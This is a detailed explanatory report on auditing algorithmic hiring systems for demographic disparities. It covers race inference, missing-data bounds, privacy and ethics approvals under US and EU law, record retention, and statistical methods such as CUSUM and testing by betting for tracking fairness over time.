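| Rich: advantaged 70%, disadvantaged 80%. Poor: advantaged 20%, disadvantaged 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Advantaged 20%, disadvantaged 10%, in both neighbourhoods | 10 | 4 | 1.6 |

Labels exaggerate the gap in the first two cases because the auditor counts successful members of the disadvantaged group as advantaged, and unsuccessful members of the advantaged group as disadvantaged. The last row matters most for hiring because it is similar to a situation where a recruiter treats people differently by race wherever they live. In that row, the true ratio between the groups' rates is 0.50, but the weighted estimate is 0.90, which would pass the four-fifths rule. Surnames and addresses together give better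 clues than an address alone, so the distortion should usually be smaller in practice. In real mortgage data, with location as the only clue, Chen and colleagues found that labels generally overstated the gap and weights tended to understate it.

In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove a stronger result: such indirect clues cannot determine the true gap without unrealistically strong assumptions, however many people the data cover. They recommend reporting the full range of gaps that the data allow. In the last row, the lender approves 17 people in the rich neighbourhood and 13 in the poor one. Those 30 people could all belong to one group or all to the other, so the true gap could be 30 points in either direction. Better clues would narrow the range, and a range that excludes zero would be convincing evidence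 of a disparity.

### LinkedIn's encrypted measurement

LinkedIn uses BISG probabilities as weights. It splits the work between two of its own teams so that neither sees a member's identity, estimated race and test results together. This method, called secure two-party computation, lets two parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other the data. Osoba and colleagues describe the steps.

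1. The testing team makes a table of member IDs and race probabilities, using BISG for most members and survey answers for those who gave them. It randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers. It also lowers probabilities above 0.825, so that nobody can recognise a survey answer by its certainty.
2. The testing team encrypts the table, sends it to the product team that runs the software under test, and deletes the original. The product team encrypts the IDs a second time, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
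3. The product team encrypts its own table of member IDs and results and sends it over. The testing team adds its layer of encryption to these IDs. Because the order of the two layers makes no difference, a member has the same scrambled ID in both tables. The testing team matches the rows and then deletes the IDs.
4. The testing team decrypts the race probabilities, which no longer have IDs attached, and uses them to weight and add up the results. The results stay encrypted throughout, because the encryption allows addition and multiplication by a known number.
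5. The product team decrypts only the totals and calculates a figure for each group.

The random changes in the first step provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person from the data. With six categories, LinkedIn keeps a true answer with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+5}$$

where a larger ε means weaker protection. LinkedIn sets ε at 4.5, which gives 94.7%. Osoba and colleagues concede that this would be weak protection alone and rely on the encryption and deletion for the rest. Members can opt out, and LinkedIn stores no estimated race for any individual.

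In a test on artificial data, the encrypted calculation came within 0.0003 of the known answers. LinkedIn then measured two live ranking systems and found no statistically significant racial differences. This is fairly weak evidence of equal treatment. Including members whose names and addresses reveal little about their race shrinks the measured gaps, and the confidence intervals don't account for errors in the race estimates. LinkedIn also reports a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, which can miss differences that a direct test would find significant.

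The design protects members well but makes a longitudinal audit harder. LinkedIn has to estimate race again each time, so a member who moves to a different ZIP code gets new probabilities even though her race has not changed. An outside auditor also has to trust LinkedIn's account, since both teams belong to the company.

### Calculating the range that missing answers allow

An auditor can calculate how much the missing answers might matter without inferring them. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 200 do not state their sex.

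| | Applied | Passed | Rejected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 80 | 320 | 20% |
| Women | 400 | 64 | 336 | 16% |
| Unknown | 200 | 36 | 164 | 18% |

Among people who answered, the women's impact ratio is 0.80. The worst case for women is that all 36 unknown people who passed are men and all 164 who failed are women:

$$\frac{64/(400+164)}{(80+36)/(400+36)} = \frac{11.3\%}{26.6\%} \approx 0.43$$

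In the opposite case, the women's rate is 100/436, or 22.9%, and the men's is 80/564, or 14.2%. Women now have the highest selection rate, so their impact ratio is 1.00 and the men's is 0.62. With a fifth of the answers missing, the data are compatible with severe adverse impact against either sex.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version for New York's published audits, most of which lack demographic data for some applicants. It adds all applicants whose group is unknown to each group in turn and leaves the other groups' rates unchanged. This requires only the number of unknown applicants, but it ignores how many of them passed and how their absence affects the comparison group's rate. In the example, it gives a lowest ratio of 0.53, which is not the true minimum.

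The extreme cases are improbable, and a little more information narrows the range considerably. If women make up 40% to 60% of the people who did not answer and passed, and 40% to 60% of those who did not answer and failed, the ratio lies between 0.73 and 0.95. The auditor could justify these limits by contacting a random sample of the people who did not answer, or by checking their first names. She should publish both ranges, because the narrow one is reliable only if the assumed limits are correct.

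### How a change in response rates creates a false trend

A steady amount of missing data can distort every round of an audit in much the same way. A change in how much is missing is more dangerous for anyone following a trend. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply each year, and 20% of the men and 16% of the women pass. In the first year, the employer asks about sex on the application form, and 80% of every group answers, whether successful or rejected. In the second year, it moves the question to a survey sent after the decision. Of the successful applicants, 80% still answer, but only 50% of rejected men and 40% of rejected women do.

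| | Men: known applicants / passed | Women: known applicants / passed | Measured impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 800 / 160 (20.0%) | 800 / 128 (16.0%) | 0.80 |
| Year 2 | 560 / 160 (28.6%) | 464 / 128 (27.6%) | 0.97 |

The employer appears to have almost eliminated the disparity by moving a question. A general rule explains the change. Call the number who pass divided by the number who fail the odds of passing. Then, for each group,

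$$\text{measured odds} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{\text{response rate of those who passed}}{\text{response rate of those who failed}}$$

In the second year, the multiplier is 1.6 for men and 2.0 for women. A fall in the overall response rate would do no harm if applicants who passed and those who failed were still equally likely to answer. Employers should therefore ask for demographic data before the decision, at the same point each year, and keep the answers from the people making the decision.

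The auditor cannot calculate the response rates in this formula directly, because she does not know the sex of the applicants who did not answer. But she does know whether they passed, so she can check their pass rate without any demographic data. In the first year, 18% of them had passed, the same as among all applicants. In the second year, only 7% had. This drop suggests that the two ratios are not comparable.

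A vendor's coverage can also change when a client starts or stops allowing it to collect demographic data. If a large warehouse employer lets the vendor collect race for the first time, the data will suddenly include thousands of warehouse applicants, and the pooled ratio may jump. Comparing only employers that allowed collection in both years avoids this.

### Groups too small to report

Barcelona Activa's records contain about 497,000 entries, of which only 285 are for non-binary people and those who chose "other". Galdón-Clavell suggests that such people may be rare in the population, that the registration form may have failed to record them, or that they may fear discrimination. The agency shortlisted them at 3.5%, against 11.9% for men, a ratio of 0.295. She rightly calls this result indicative, since it is based on only ten shortlistings. Each entry pairs a candidate with a vacancy,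 so the 285 entries may represent far fewer people. Even if every entry were a different person, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.53. She also reports that the agency forwarded none of these candidates to employers. That finding adds little, because the agency forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates, and at that rate it would forward none out of 285 by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

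Even a very large dataset may include too few people from a small group to analyze each position separately. About 0.07% of pymetrics applicants, or roughly 2,400 people, gave their gender as "other". That averages fewer than two per position, and Bommasani and colleagues required at least 30 applicants.

New York lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) shows that several groups fall below that threshold in the city's own population. American Indian and Alaska Native women make up 0.11% of residents, and multiracial women 1.83%. A minimum number of applicants would be a better threshold than a percentage, because in a dataset the size of pymetrics', a group just under 2% could contain more than 67,000 people, which is enough to calculate a reliable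 impact ratio.

Disabled applicants are even harder to count, because auditors can't infer disability from a name or an address and must rely on what applicants disclose. A single "disabled" category can also hide a problem that affects only one disability. Suppose 100 disabled people apply, 10 of them deaf, and a video interview rejects every deaf applicant. If the other 90 pass at 20%, the same rate as everyone else, the pass rate for the whole category is 18%, for an impact ratio of 0.90.

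If a demographic group is too small to report, the auditor can keep the counts and investigate individual complaints until combining data across years or employers makes the group large enough. Publishing figures for very small groups can expose people. For example, if an employer reports that neither of its two non-binary applicants reached an interview, anyone who knows them learns what happened to their applications.

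## Which privacy and ethics approvals does an audit need?

The approvals depend on who performs the audit and where the applicants live. An American employer that checks its own hiring records usually needs no outside approval. University researchers who want the same records first need a decision from an ethics board. Anyone who handles data on applicants in the European Union needs a legal basis, and a further one if the data include ethnicity or health.

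### Ethics review and exemption

At American universities, an institutional review board weighs a study's risks to its participants. The federal rules cover research, meaning work designed to produce general knowledge, so a company's private compliance audit normally falls outside them. Company teams that publish their work may not have faced a board either. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026), which analyses chat transcripts from a commercial platform, had no formal review and lists this as a limitation. It also acknowledges that users who agree to a platform's terms have not given informed consent to research. Applicants who tick a box before submitting a CV have not given it either.

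The amount of review a hiring audit needs depends mostly on how much it involves real people. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested résumé-screening software with invented résumés and needed no approval because it had no human participants. But the résumés included Gmail addresses in the form firstname.lastname, which could have belonged to real people, and the author had to deal with that before releasing the data.

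A study that involves people can still be exempt if it fits a low-risk category in the federal rules. For *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) paid Facebook and LinkedIn to show advertisements for real vacancies and compared how many men and women saw them. They collected no data on individual users, and their review board classed the study as exempt. The relevant category for records of past applicants is 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4), which covers existing information that is public. It also covers information that researchers record in a form that does not readily identify anyone, provided they don't contact the people or try to identify them.

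The LinkedIn search audit also received an exemption, from the University of Southern California, although it handled far more personal data. Behzad and colleagues collected names, links to photographs and work histories without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge. They describe the data as publicly available on LinkedIn's recruiting platform, but only users with a recruiter's account can see the rankings. The exemption settles only the ethics question under American rules. It gives the researchers no rights against LinkedIn and would not have been enough in the EU, where data protection law also covers information people have made public.

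Researchers can still take precautions when their study is exempt from ethics review. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025) draws on Reddit posts in which job seekers describe discrimination. The study qualified for exemption, but the researchers consulted their ethics committee informally. They paraphrased quotes from the posts, then searched for each paraphrase on Google and Reddit to check that it didn't lead back to the original.

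An audit that has to link identifiable records usually needs more than an exemption. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), a study of PhD applications, is a good model. The University of Michigan's review board gave it expedited review, a lighter procedure for minimal-risk research, and did not require fresh consent from applicants. The approved protocol listed the outside data the researchers would link to the applications, such as census and property records. They used names and other direct identifiers only to make those links, and a separate memorandum set out how they had to secure and dispose of the data.

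The pymetrics researchers went through a board review and a data risk assessment at their research institution. The board considers whether a study treats people acceptably. The risk assessment covers practical matters such as where the files will be stored, who can open them and what a leak would expose. The records used by Bommasani and colleagues contained no names, but they combined race, gender and country with the employer, position and application date. Someone who knew that a particular person had applied for a particular job that week might well have been able to find her row. Removing names is therefore a poor reason to skip the data risk assessment.

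A team that plans several audit rounds should describe all of them in its first protocol, including how it will link records from one year to the next. Otherwise it may have to return to the ethics board each year, and may find out in the third year that it had no approval to keep the identifiers from the first.

### A lawful basis and a new purpose

Approval in the United States doesn't establish that an audit meets European privacy rules. For instance, London was the most common city among the pymetrics applicants, and the United Kingdom has kept its own version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

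Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs a lawful basis. Consent is often a poor one, because applicants who want the job are hardly free to refuse, and those who do refuse are missing from the audit data. Employers more often rely on legitimate interests, which means showing that the audit serves a real need and that applicants' interests do not outweigh it. A public university or employment agency may be able to rely on a task in the public interest.

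The auditor also has to justify the change of purpose, since applicants supplied their data to get a job. The GDPR allows reuse for a compatible purpose, and compatibility depends partly on how closely the two purposes are related, how sensitive the data are and how the reuse could affect the people concerned. An employer auditing its own hiring has a good argument, because the audit is closely related to the original purpose and isn't used to make decisions about any applicant. A vendor that wants to pool records from many clients has a weaker argument. It may also need each client's agreement, because vendors often handle applicants' data only on the employer's instructions.

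Reusing personal data for scientific research is presumed compatible with the original purpose, according to a factsheet on new guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which brings together the national regulators. Researchers still need a lawful basis and safeguards. The guidelines were published as a draft in April 2026, and the Board took comments until 25 June, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026).

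Whether a fairness audit counts as research is less clear. According to Pearl Cohen's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research* (2026), a project that meets six factors is presumed to be research, and anyone whose project misses one must justify calling it research. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The European Data Protection Board Releases New Guidelines* notes that profit-making research can qualify, but internal analytics done solely for marketing cannot. The presumption no longer applies if a project turns commercial, according to Cuatrecasas' *Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research*. A university study with published methods should therefore qualify. A vendor that commissions a yearly certificate to show its customers would have trouble justifying the audit as research, and should plan to pass the ordinary compatibility test.

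### Ethnicity, health and the AI Act

Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the processing of especially sensitive data, including racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used for identification, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. It does not list sex or age. An auditor in the EU can therefore compare women with men on an ordinary lawful basis, but also needs an Article 9 exception to compare ethnic groups or study disabled applicants. An auditor who guesses ethnicity from surnames still needs the exception, because the article applies to any data "revealing" ethnic origin.

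Explicit consent is one exception to the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data such as ethnicity. Others cover research and substantial public interest, but both require a further EU or national law. The EU's AI Act originally supplied such a law only for providers of high-risk systems, which in hiring means the vendors. An employer that wanted to check its own results by ethnicity needed another legal basis.

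The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this in July 2026. It deleted the old provision, Article 10(5), and replaced it with Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended in January that any extension remain limited to what is strictly necessary, and the final text uses those words for vendors and deployers alike. A company that relies on Article 4a has to meet six conditions:

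1. It cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
2. It limits reuse of the sensitive data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
3. It controls and documents access, and only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
4. It does not transmit the data to other parties or let them have access.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
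6. It records why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Companies can already use the permission in Article 4a because it belongs to a chapter of the AI Act that is in force, although the Act's main duties for hiring systems start only on 2 December 2027. Article 4a does not require deployers to look for bias, so an employer can still choose not to collect figures by ethnicity.

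The fourth condition is a serious obstacle to independent audits. A vendor can analyse its applicants' ethnicity itself, but giving the records to an outside auditor, or even letting the auditor look at them, seems to break the rule. An auditor working under contract on the vendor's instructions is arguably not an "other party", but isn't very independent either. It is safer for the auditor to write the code and the vendor to run it and return only totals. Outside researchers can instead look for another exception, such as explicit consent or a national research law.

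It is also uncertain how far Article 4a applies beyond the software. According to the regulation's preamble, deployers' own actions can cause bias, which suggests that an employer could examine what its recruiters do with a ranking. The permission is harder to apply to interviews that involve no software. An audit of the whole pipeline may therefore need one legal ground for screening and another for interviews.

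### Impact assessments and employee representatives

An organisation in the EU must write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment describes the planned use, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. An audit that handles ethnicity or health data for thousands of applicants will almost certainly need one. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the organisation must consult its national regulator before it starts.

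The AI Act also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, but in hiring this applies mainly to public bodies and private providers of public services. It would cover a public employment agency like Barcelona Activa but not an ordinary private employer. Since the 2026 amendment, deployers can refer to their data protection assessment or copy in the relevant parts, and the EU's AI Office must produce a template. An agency planning yearly audits could write one assessment for the whole series and revise it when the software, the data or the auditor changes.

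An organisation carrying out a data protection impact assessment must seek the views of the people affected or their representatives "where appropriate". The AI Act will require employers only to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Stronger rights come from national law and collective agreements, which Article 2(11) of the Act leaves in place, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

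Germany has some of the strongest rules. A works council, the elected body that represents a company's staff, must agree to the contents of personnel questionnaires and to guidelines for selecting staff, so an employer that wants to add a demographic question to its application form will probably need the council's consent. The employer also needs consent for technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This includes a system that logs each recruiter's search terms and rejections, which are among the most useful records an auditor can have. The employer can make agreement easier by promising to use the logs only for audits and to report results for teams, never for individual recruiters.

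Works councils represent current employees, but rejected applicants have the most at stake in an audit and usually have no one to represent them. An employer could therefore also consult a job seekers' organisation or an equality body.

### How long to keep applicants' records

Privacy law limits how long employers can keep the records that a longitudinal audit needs. The GDPR sets no fixed period for applicants' data, but an organisation may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as it needs them. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, treats four weeks after the end of a recruitment procedure as the usual limit, or a year with the applicant's consent. Discrimination law favours keeping these records, because a rejected applicant can prove little without them.

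| Rule | What the organisation keeps | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, vendors and deployers | Logs that a high-risk system generates automatically | Six months |
| EU AI Act, vendors | Technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| US federal regulation, private employers | Applications and other hiring records | One year from the record or the decision, whichever is later, and until the case ends if someone files a charge |
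| US Uniform Guidelines | Data on adverse impact at each stage | No single period, but collection continues for at least two years after adverse impact disappears |
| California | Applications, and data that automated decision systems use or produce | Four years |

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for a yearly audit. If an employer deletes logs after six months, an auditor who arrives each January will have none from the first half of the previous year. Data protection law also takes precedence over the requirement, which won't apply to most hiring systems that were on the market before December 2027 unless their design changes significantly after that. Of the rules in the table, only California's, in force since October 2025, would reliably give an auditor several years of individual records.

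The American federal rules may soon weaken. A rule proposed by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2026) would end the reports in which larger employers state the race and sex of their workforce, and the related record-keeping rules. The existing duties stand until there is a final rule (Foley & Lardner, *EEOC Moves Forward with Proposal to End EEO-1 Reporting*, 2026). The Commission also plans to rescind the record-keeping parts of the Uniform Guidelines. These parts require employers to keep enough records to assess the impact of their selection procedures, according to ASE's *What's New at the EEOC*. If both plans succeed, employers outside states like California will have less reason to keep the data that an audit needs.

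A multinational employer that follows each country's data-retention rules will create an archive that misleads when used to compare years. After three years, it may hold full records for its Californian applicants and almost none for its Dutch ones. A chart drawn from the surviving records would then compare mostly Californian applicants from the earlier year with applicants from all locations in the current year. The auditor should compare only places with complete records for both years.

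Individual deletion requests can distort the impact ratio in the same way as uneven response rates. If 200 of 1,000 men and 160 of 1,000 women pass, the women's impact ratio is 0.80. If a tenth of the rejected women then have their data erased and no men do, the ratio appears to rise to 0.87. The employer must honour valid requests, but it can avoid this by counting everyone before it deletes any data.

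Under the GDPR, organisations may store data for longer if they use them solely for research and apply safeguards. A university could therefore follow applicants for years after the employer has deleted its own copies, unless the university's contract forbids this. The pymetrics agreement, for instance, required the researchers to delete everything within 24 hours of the agreement ending.

### Records that survive deletion

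The simplest compromise is to save a dated table of totals before deleting the individual records. For each month, job, stage and demographic group, the employer records how many people entered and how many passed. A later auditor can use these counts to calculate position-level impact ratios, run significance tests and adjust for a changing mix of jobs. If the employer also counts how many people in each group fell into each score band, the auditor can estimate the effect of a different cut-off. With each table, the employer should record the software version and the definitions in use at the time.

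Totals cannot show what happened to the same person across applications. Suppose the same 100 people apply for two jobs, and each employer rejects 50 of them. The totals would be the same whether 0 people, 50 people, or any number in between were rejected from both. Bommasani and colleagues counted the people whom the software rejected everywhere, which they could do only because each applicant had a lasting ID.

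An employer can create an ID that links an applicant's records across audits without giving the auditor any names. It runs each applicant's email address and a secret key through a function that produces a scrambled code. The same address gives the same code every year, so the auditor can match records. The key prevents others who have a list of email addresses from calculating the codes and identifying applicants, so it should stay with someone who never sees the audit data. The method fails for applicants who change their email address, and destroying the key makes it impossible to link later records to earlier ones.

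Pseudonymous records remain personal data for a company that can reverse the codes, so its deletion deadlines still apply. An auditor without the key is in a better position, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The Council of the EU (2026) was still negotiating a new GDPR article on this, including what happens when a company passes the data to someone who can identify the people in it.

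When individual records cannot be moved, an auditor can work in a secure analysis room, a restricted computer system where approved people run their analyses and take out only tables that someone has checked. This prevents stray copies, but the ban in Article 4a on access by other parties still applies. If the company runs the auditor's code instead, the auditor has to trust that it used the full data. The company can compute a digital fingerprint of the dataset when each period closes and give it to the auditor, who can then detect any later change, but not changes made before the fingerprint was computed.

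Published totals still need a minimum group size. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* reports only on groups of at least 30 people across employers, or 10 within a single employer. A minimum alone is not enough for a recurring audit, because readers can subtract one table from the next. Suppose an employer reports that 12 deaf people applied from January to March and 3 passed, and then that 13 applied from January to April and 3 passed. Both tables meet a minimum of 10, but together they reveal that the one deaf person who applied in April was rejected. Publishing periods that don't overlap prevents this, as long as each period meets the minimum. Readers can also use subtraction within a table that hides one group but prints the total, so the employer has to hide a second group as well.

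## How are fairness figures tracked from month to month?

An employer that keeps good records can recompute its impact ratio every month. The ratio will rise and fall even if the employer treats everyone alike, because different people apply each month. Anyone tracking it needs a rule for telling a real change from chance, and the rule has to stay reliable however often they check.

### How precise is one month's ratio?

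Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply in a month, and 120 men (30%) and 96 women (24%) pass. The women's impact ratio is 0.80. To find out how far chance could have moved it, an auditor needs the variance, a measure of random spread. A selection rate p among n applicants has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The calculation works best on the logarithm of the rate, whose variance is roughly (1 − p)/(np), because ratios are then spread more evenly around their true value. The variances of the two groups add up, so the 95% confidence interval for a ratio R is

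$$R \times \exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-p_1}{n_1p_1}+\frac{1-p_2}{n_2p_2}}\right)$$

Here the sum under the root is 0.70/120 + 0.76/96, or 0.01375, and its root is 0.117. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.23, and e raised to that power is 1.26. The lower limit is 0.80 / 1.26, or 0.64, and the upper limit is 0.80 × 1.26, or 1.01. One month's data are therefore compatible with anything from severe adverse impact to equal treatment.

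*Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives a large-sample interval for the ratio itself, without logarithms. In this example, the interval runs from 0.62 to 0.98, which excludes equality. The z-test gives 1.91, just short of the usual 1.96 threshold, so it doesn't rule out equality, and neither does the logarithmic interval. With results this close, the auditor should have chosen the method in advance.

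Pooling several months narrows the interval. The table assumes that the selection rates stay the same throughout.

| Period | Applicants in each group | 95% interval around 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 400 | 0.64 to 1.01 |
| Quarter | 1,200 | 0.70 to 0.91 |
| Year | 4,800 | 0.75 to 0.85 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many applicants, and waiting for them can delay the discovery of a problem. For example, an employer might have 2,400 female applicants in each half of the year and pass men at 30% throughout. If women pass at 30% until the end of June and at 24% from July, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's for the calendar year is 0.90, which looks harmless. By the end of December, the employer has turned away 144 women who would have passed at the men's rate. Small employers still have little choice but to wait. The Uniform Guidelines,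 in a clause reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), allow evidence from a longer period when the numbers are too small to be reliable.

Even the yearly interval excludes 1.00 but not 0.80, so the employer can be confident that a disparity exists but not that the true ratio is below four-fifths. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes testing whether a disparity exceeds a stated tolerance, instead of whether it differs from zero. Under that approach, an auditor would report a breach of the four-fifths rule only if the evidence ruled out ratios of 0.80 and above.

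Comparing the monthly ratio with 0.80 without a significance test works badly. Simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* often produced a ratio below 0.80 when the groups did not differ, and adding a significance test removed many of these false positives. If 50 men and 50 women applied each month, all with a 30% chance of passing, one sex's pass rate would be less than 80% of the other's in nearly half of all months.

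### Why do repeated tests raise false alarms?

When the groups have equal prospects, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over twelve independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% (1 − 0.95^12). An employer that tests 50 positions every month would expect 30 false alarms a year.

Retesting a growing year-to-date total lowers the chance of a false alarm, because successive totals overlap, but does not solve this problem. The chance is still about one in five over twelve tests, and it keeps rising with further testing.

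The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the tests. Each of twelve monthly tests then uses a level of 0.42%, and a result counts only if z exceeds 2.87. This holds the yearly risk of a false alarm to 5% but makes real disparities harder to detect. In the example, the chance of detecting the gap in any one month drops from about 48% to 17%. If the audit has no end date, the auditor can halve the level each time, using 2.5% for the first test and 1.25% for the second. By the twelfth test the level is about 0.001%, so only a very large disparity would be detected.

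Auditors who test many positions at once can use the milder Benjamini-Hochberg correction. They rank the positions from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme by chance. With m positions, they find the last one whose p-value is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided by m, then flag it and every position before it. At pymetrics, this cut the number of positions flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82, and against Hispanic applicants from 46 to 6, according to figures in Bommasani and colleagues. The evidence of adverse impact in individual positions was evidently much stronger for Black applicants.

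A correction for multiple testing covers one batch of tests, so an auditor who repeats the tests every month still accumulates false alarms. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that monitoring subgroups in medical software requires a correction both across the subgroups and over time.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

An auditor can track a monthly fairness figure with a control chart, which factories use to detect when a machine drifts. The auditor records a baseline, estimates how much the figure normally varies, and raises an alarm when a month's figure is more than three standard deviations (σ) from the baseline. If men and women both pass at 30%, the gap between them has a σ of about 3.2 percentage points. The chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 months, or 31 years. But it would take more than eight months on average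 to detect a lasting gap of six points, because the auditor assesses each month separately.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that point in the same direction. The usual version, set out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), is

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - \mu_0 - k)$$

where xᵢ is this month's figure, μ₀ is the baseline and k is an allowance for ordinary noise, often half of σ. The alarm threshold is commonly four σ. A second sum can watch for changes in the other direction.

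In the hiring example, the baseline gap is zero, the allowance is 1.6 points and the threshold is 12.8. The table shows a system that starts to favour men in month 5.

| Month | Men's rate minus women's (points) | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 5 | 9.6 |
| 7 | 6 | 14.0 (alarm) |

No single month here is significant at the 5% level, but three moderately bad months in a row are enough to trigger the CUSUM's alarm.

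Medical researchers have already applied CUSUMs to subgroups, for instance in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025). Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested the method on a fairness gap. They simulated 16 disease-prediction tasks in three patient populations each, for a total of 48 runs. In windows of 1,200 patients, they tracked the difference in error rates between commercially insured patients and those on Medicaid or without insurance, and they widened this gap partway through.

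| Alarm threshold | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average windows between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 |
| 6σ | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 |
| 8σ | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 |

The false alarms are far more frequent than textbook values suggest, partly because Roy and colleagues set the allowance at only about a tenth of σ. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three simulated populations, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another, which had a noisier baseline. The rule therefore gave that population a higher threshold, which the change didn't cross. The data are synthetic, but the same thing could easily happen in hiring. A vendor that sets one threshold for all its clients would probably send some of them too many alarms and miss real changes at others.

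The baseline also has to stay meaningful when the software changes. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) presents a CUSUM that controls false alarms even when developers keep updating the algorithm or clinicians change how they use it. Developers also update hiring systems, and recruiters change how they use them.

### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that lets an auditor check the result after every decision and stop at any time. Statisticians call this an anytime-valid test because its limit on false alarms holds however often the auditor checks. The auditor bets imaginary money that the system treats two groups differently.

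1. She starts with a wealth of 1.
2. She takes the next man and the next woman to receive a decision. Before looking at the outcomes, she chooses a stake λ between −0.5 and 0.5, using only earlier results. A positive stake is a bet that men do better.
3. She counts a pass as 1 and a rejection as 0, and multiplies her wealth by 1 + λ(man − woman).
4. If her wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate she will accept, she reports a disparity. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is 20.
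5. Otherwise she moves on to the next pair.

With a stake of 0.5, the first six pairs might go like this.

| Pair | Man | Woman | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Reject | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | Reject | Reject | 1.0 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Pass | Reject | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | Reject | Pass | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | Pass | Reject | 1.5 | 1.69 |
| 6 | Pass | Pass | 1.0 | 1.69 |

She is ahead, but six pairs are too few to prove anything. If the man alone passed in each of the next seven uneven pairs, her wealth would reach 28.8 and she would stop.

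The guarantee holds because the bettor fixes her stake before seeing the outcome. If men and women have the same chance of passing, the difference between the next man and the next woman is zero on average, so the average multiplier is 1 whatever the stake. The bettor's expected wealth therefore stays at 1 for as long as she plays. Suppose she plans to stop at 20 and has a probability q of ever getting there. Her expected wealth on stopping would be at least 20q, which cannot exceed 1, so q is at most 1/20. Ville's inequality, from 1939, is the general form of this argument, and its bound applies to all looks at the data combined.

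The stake doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee, but it largely determines whether the test detects a disparity. In the month with 120 successful men and 96 successful women, the applicants can be divided into 400 pairs. Typically, only the man passes in 91 pairs, only the woman passes in 67, and the other 242 leave the bettor's wealth unchanged. With a stake of 0.15, the bettor ends the month with 1.15⁹¹ × 0.85⁶⁷, or about 6.2. A second month like it would raise that to about 39, crossing the threshold partway through. With a stake of 0.5, the bettor would end the first month with less than a thousandth of the starting wealth, despite betting on the right side.

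The auditor does not know the best stake in advance, so Chugg and colleagues use a standard algorithm that starts at zero and adjusts the stake after each pair according to what would have paid. They prove that the test will eventually detect any constant gap. As the gap shrinks, the expected number of applicants needed to detect it grows a little faster than one over the square of the gap, so halving the gap more than quadruples that number.

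They also adapt the test to other situations. If several men get decisions before the next woman does, the auditor bets on the men's average. To compare five groups, she plays four simultaneous games, each between neighbouring groups on her list, and raises the threshold from 20 to 80. To ignore gaps smaller than, say, two percentage points, she subtracts 0.02 from the difference before each bet and plays one game in each direction, with a threshold of 40. For the four-fifths rule, she could bet on 0.8 × man − woman with stakes from 0 to 1, which favours her only if the women's selection rate is below four-fifths of the men's.

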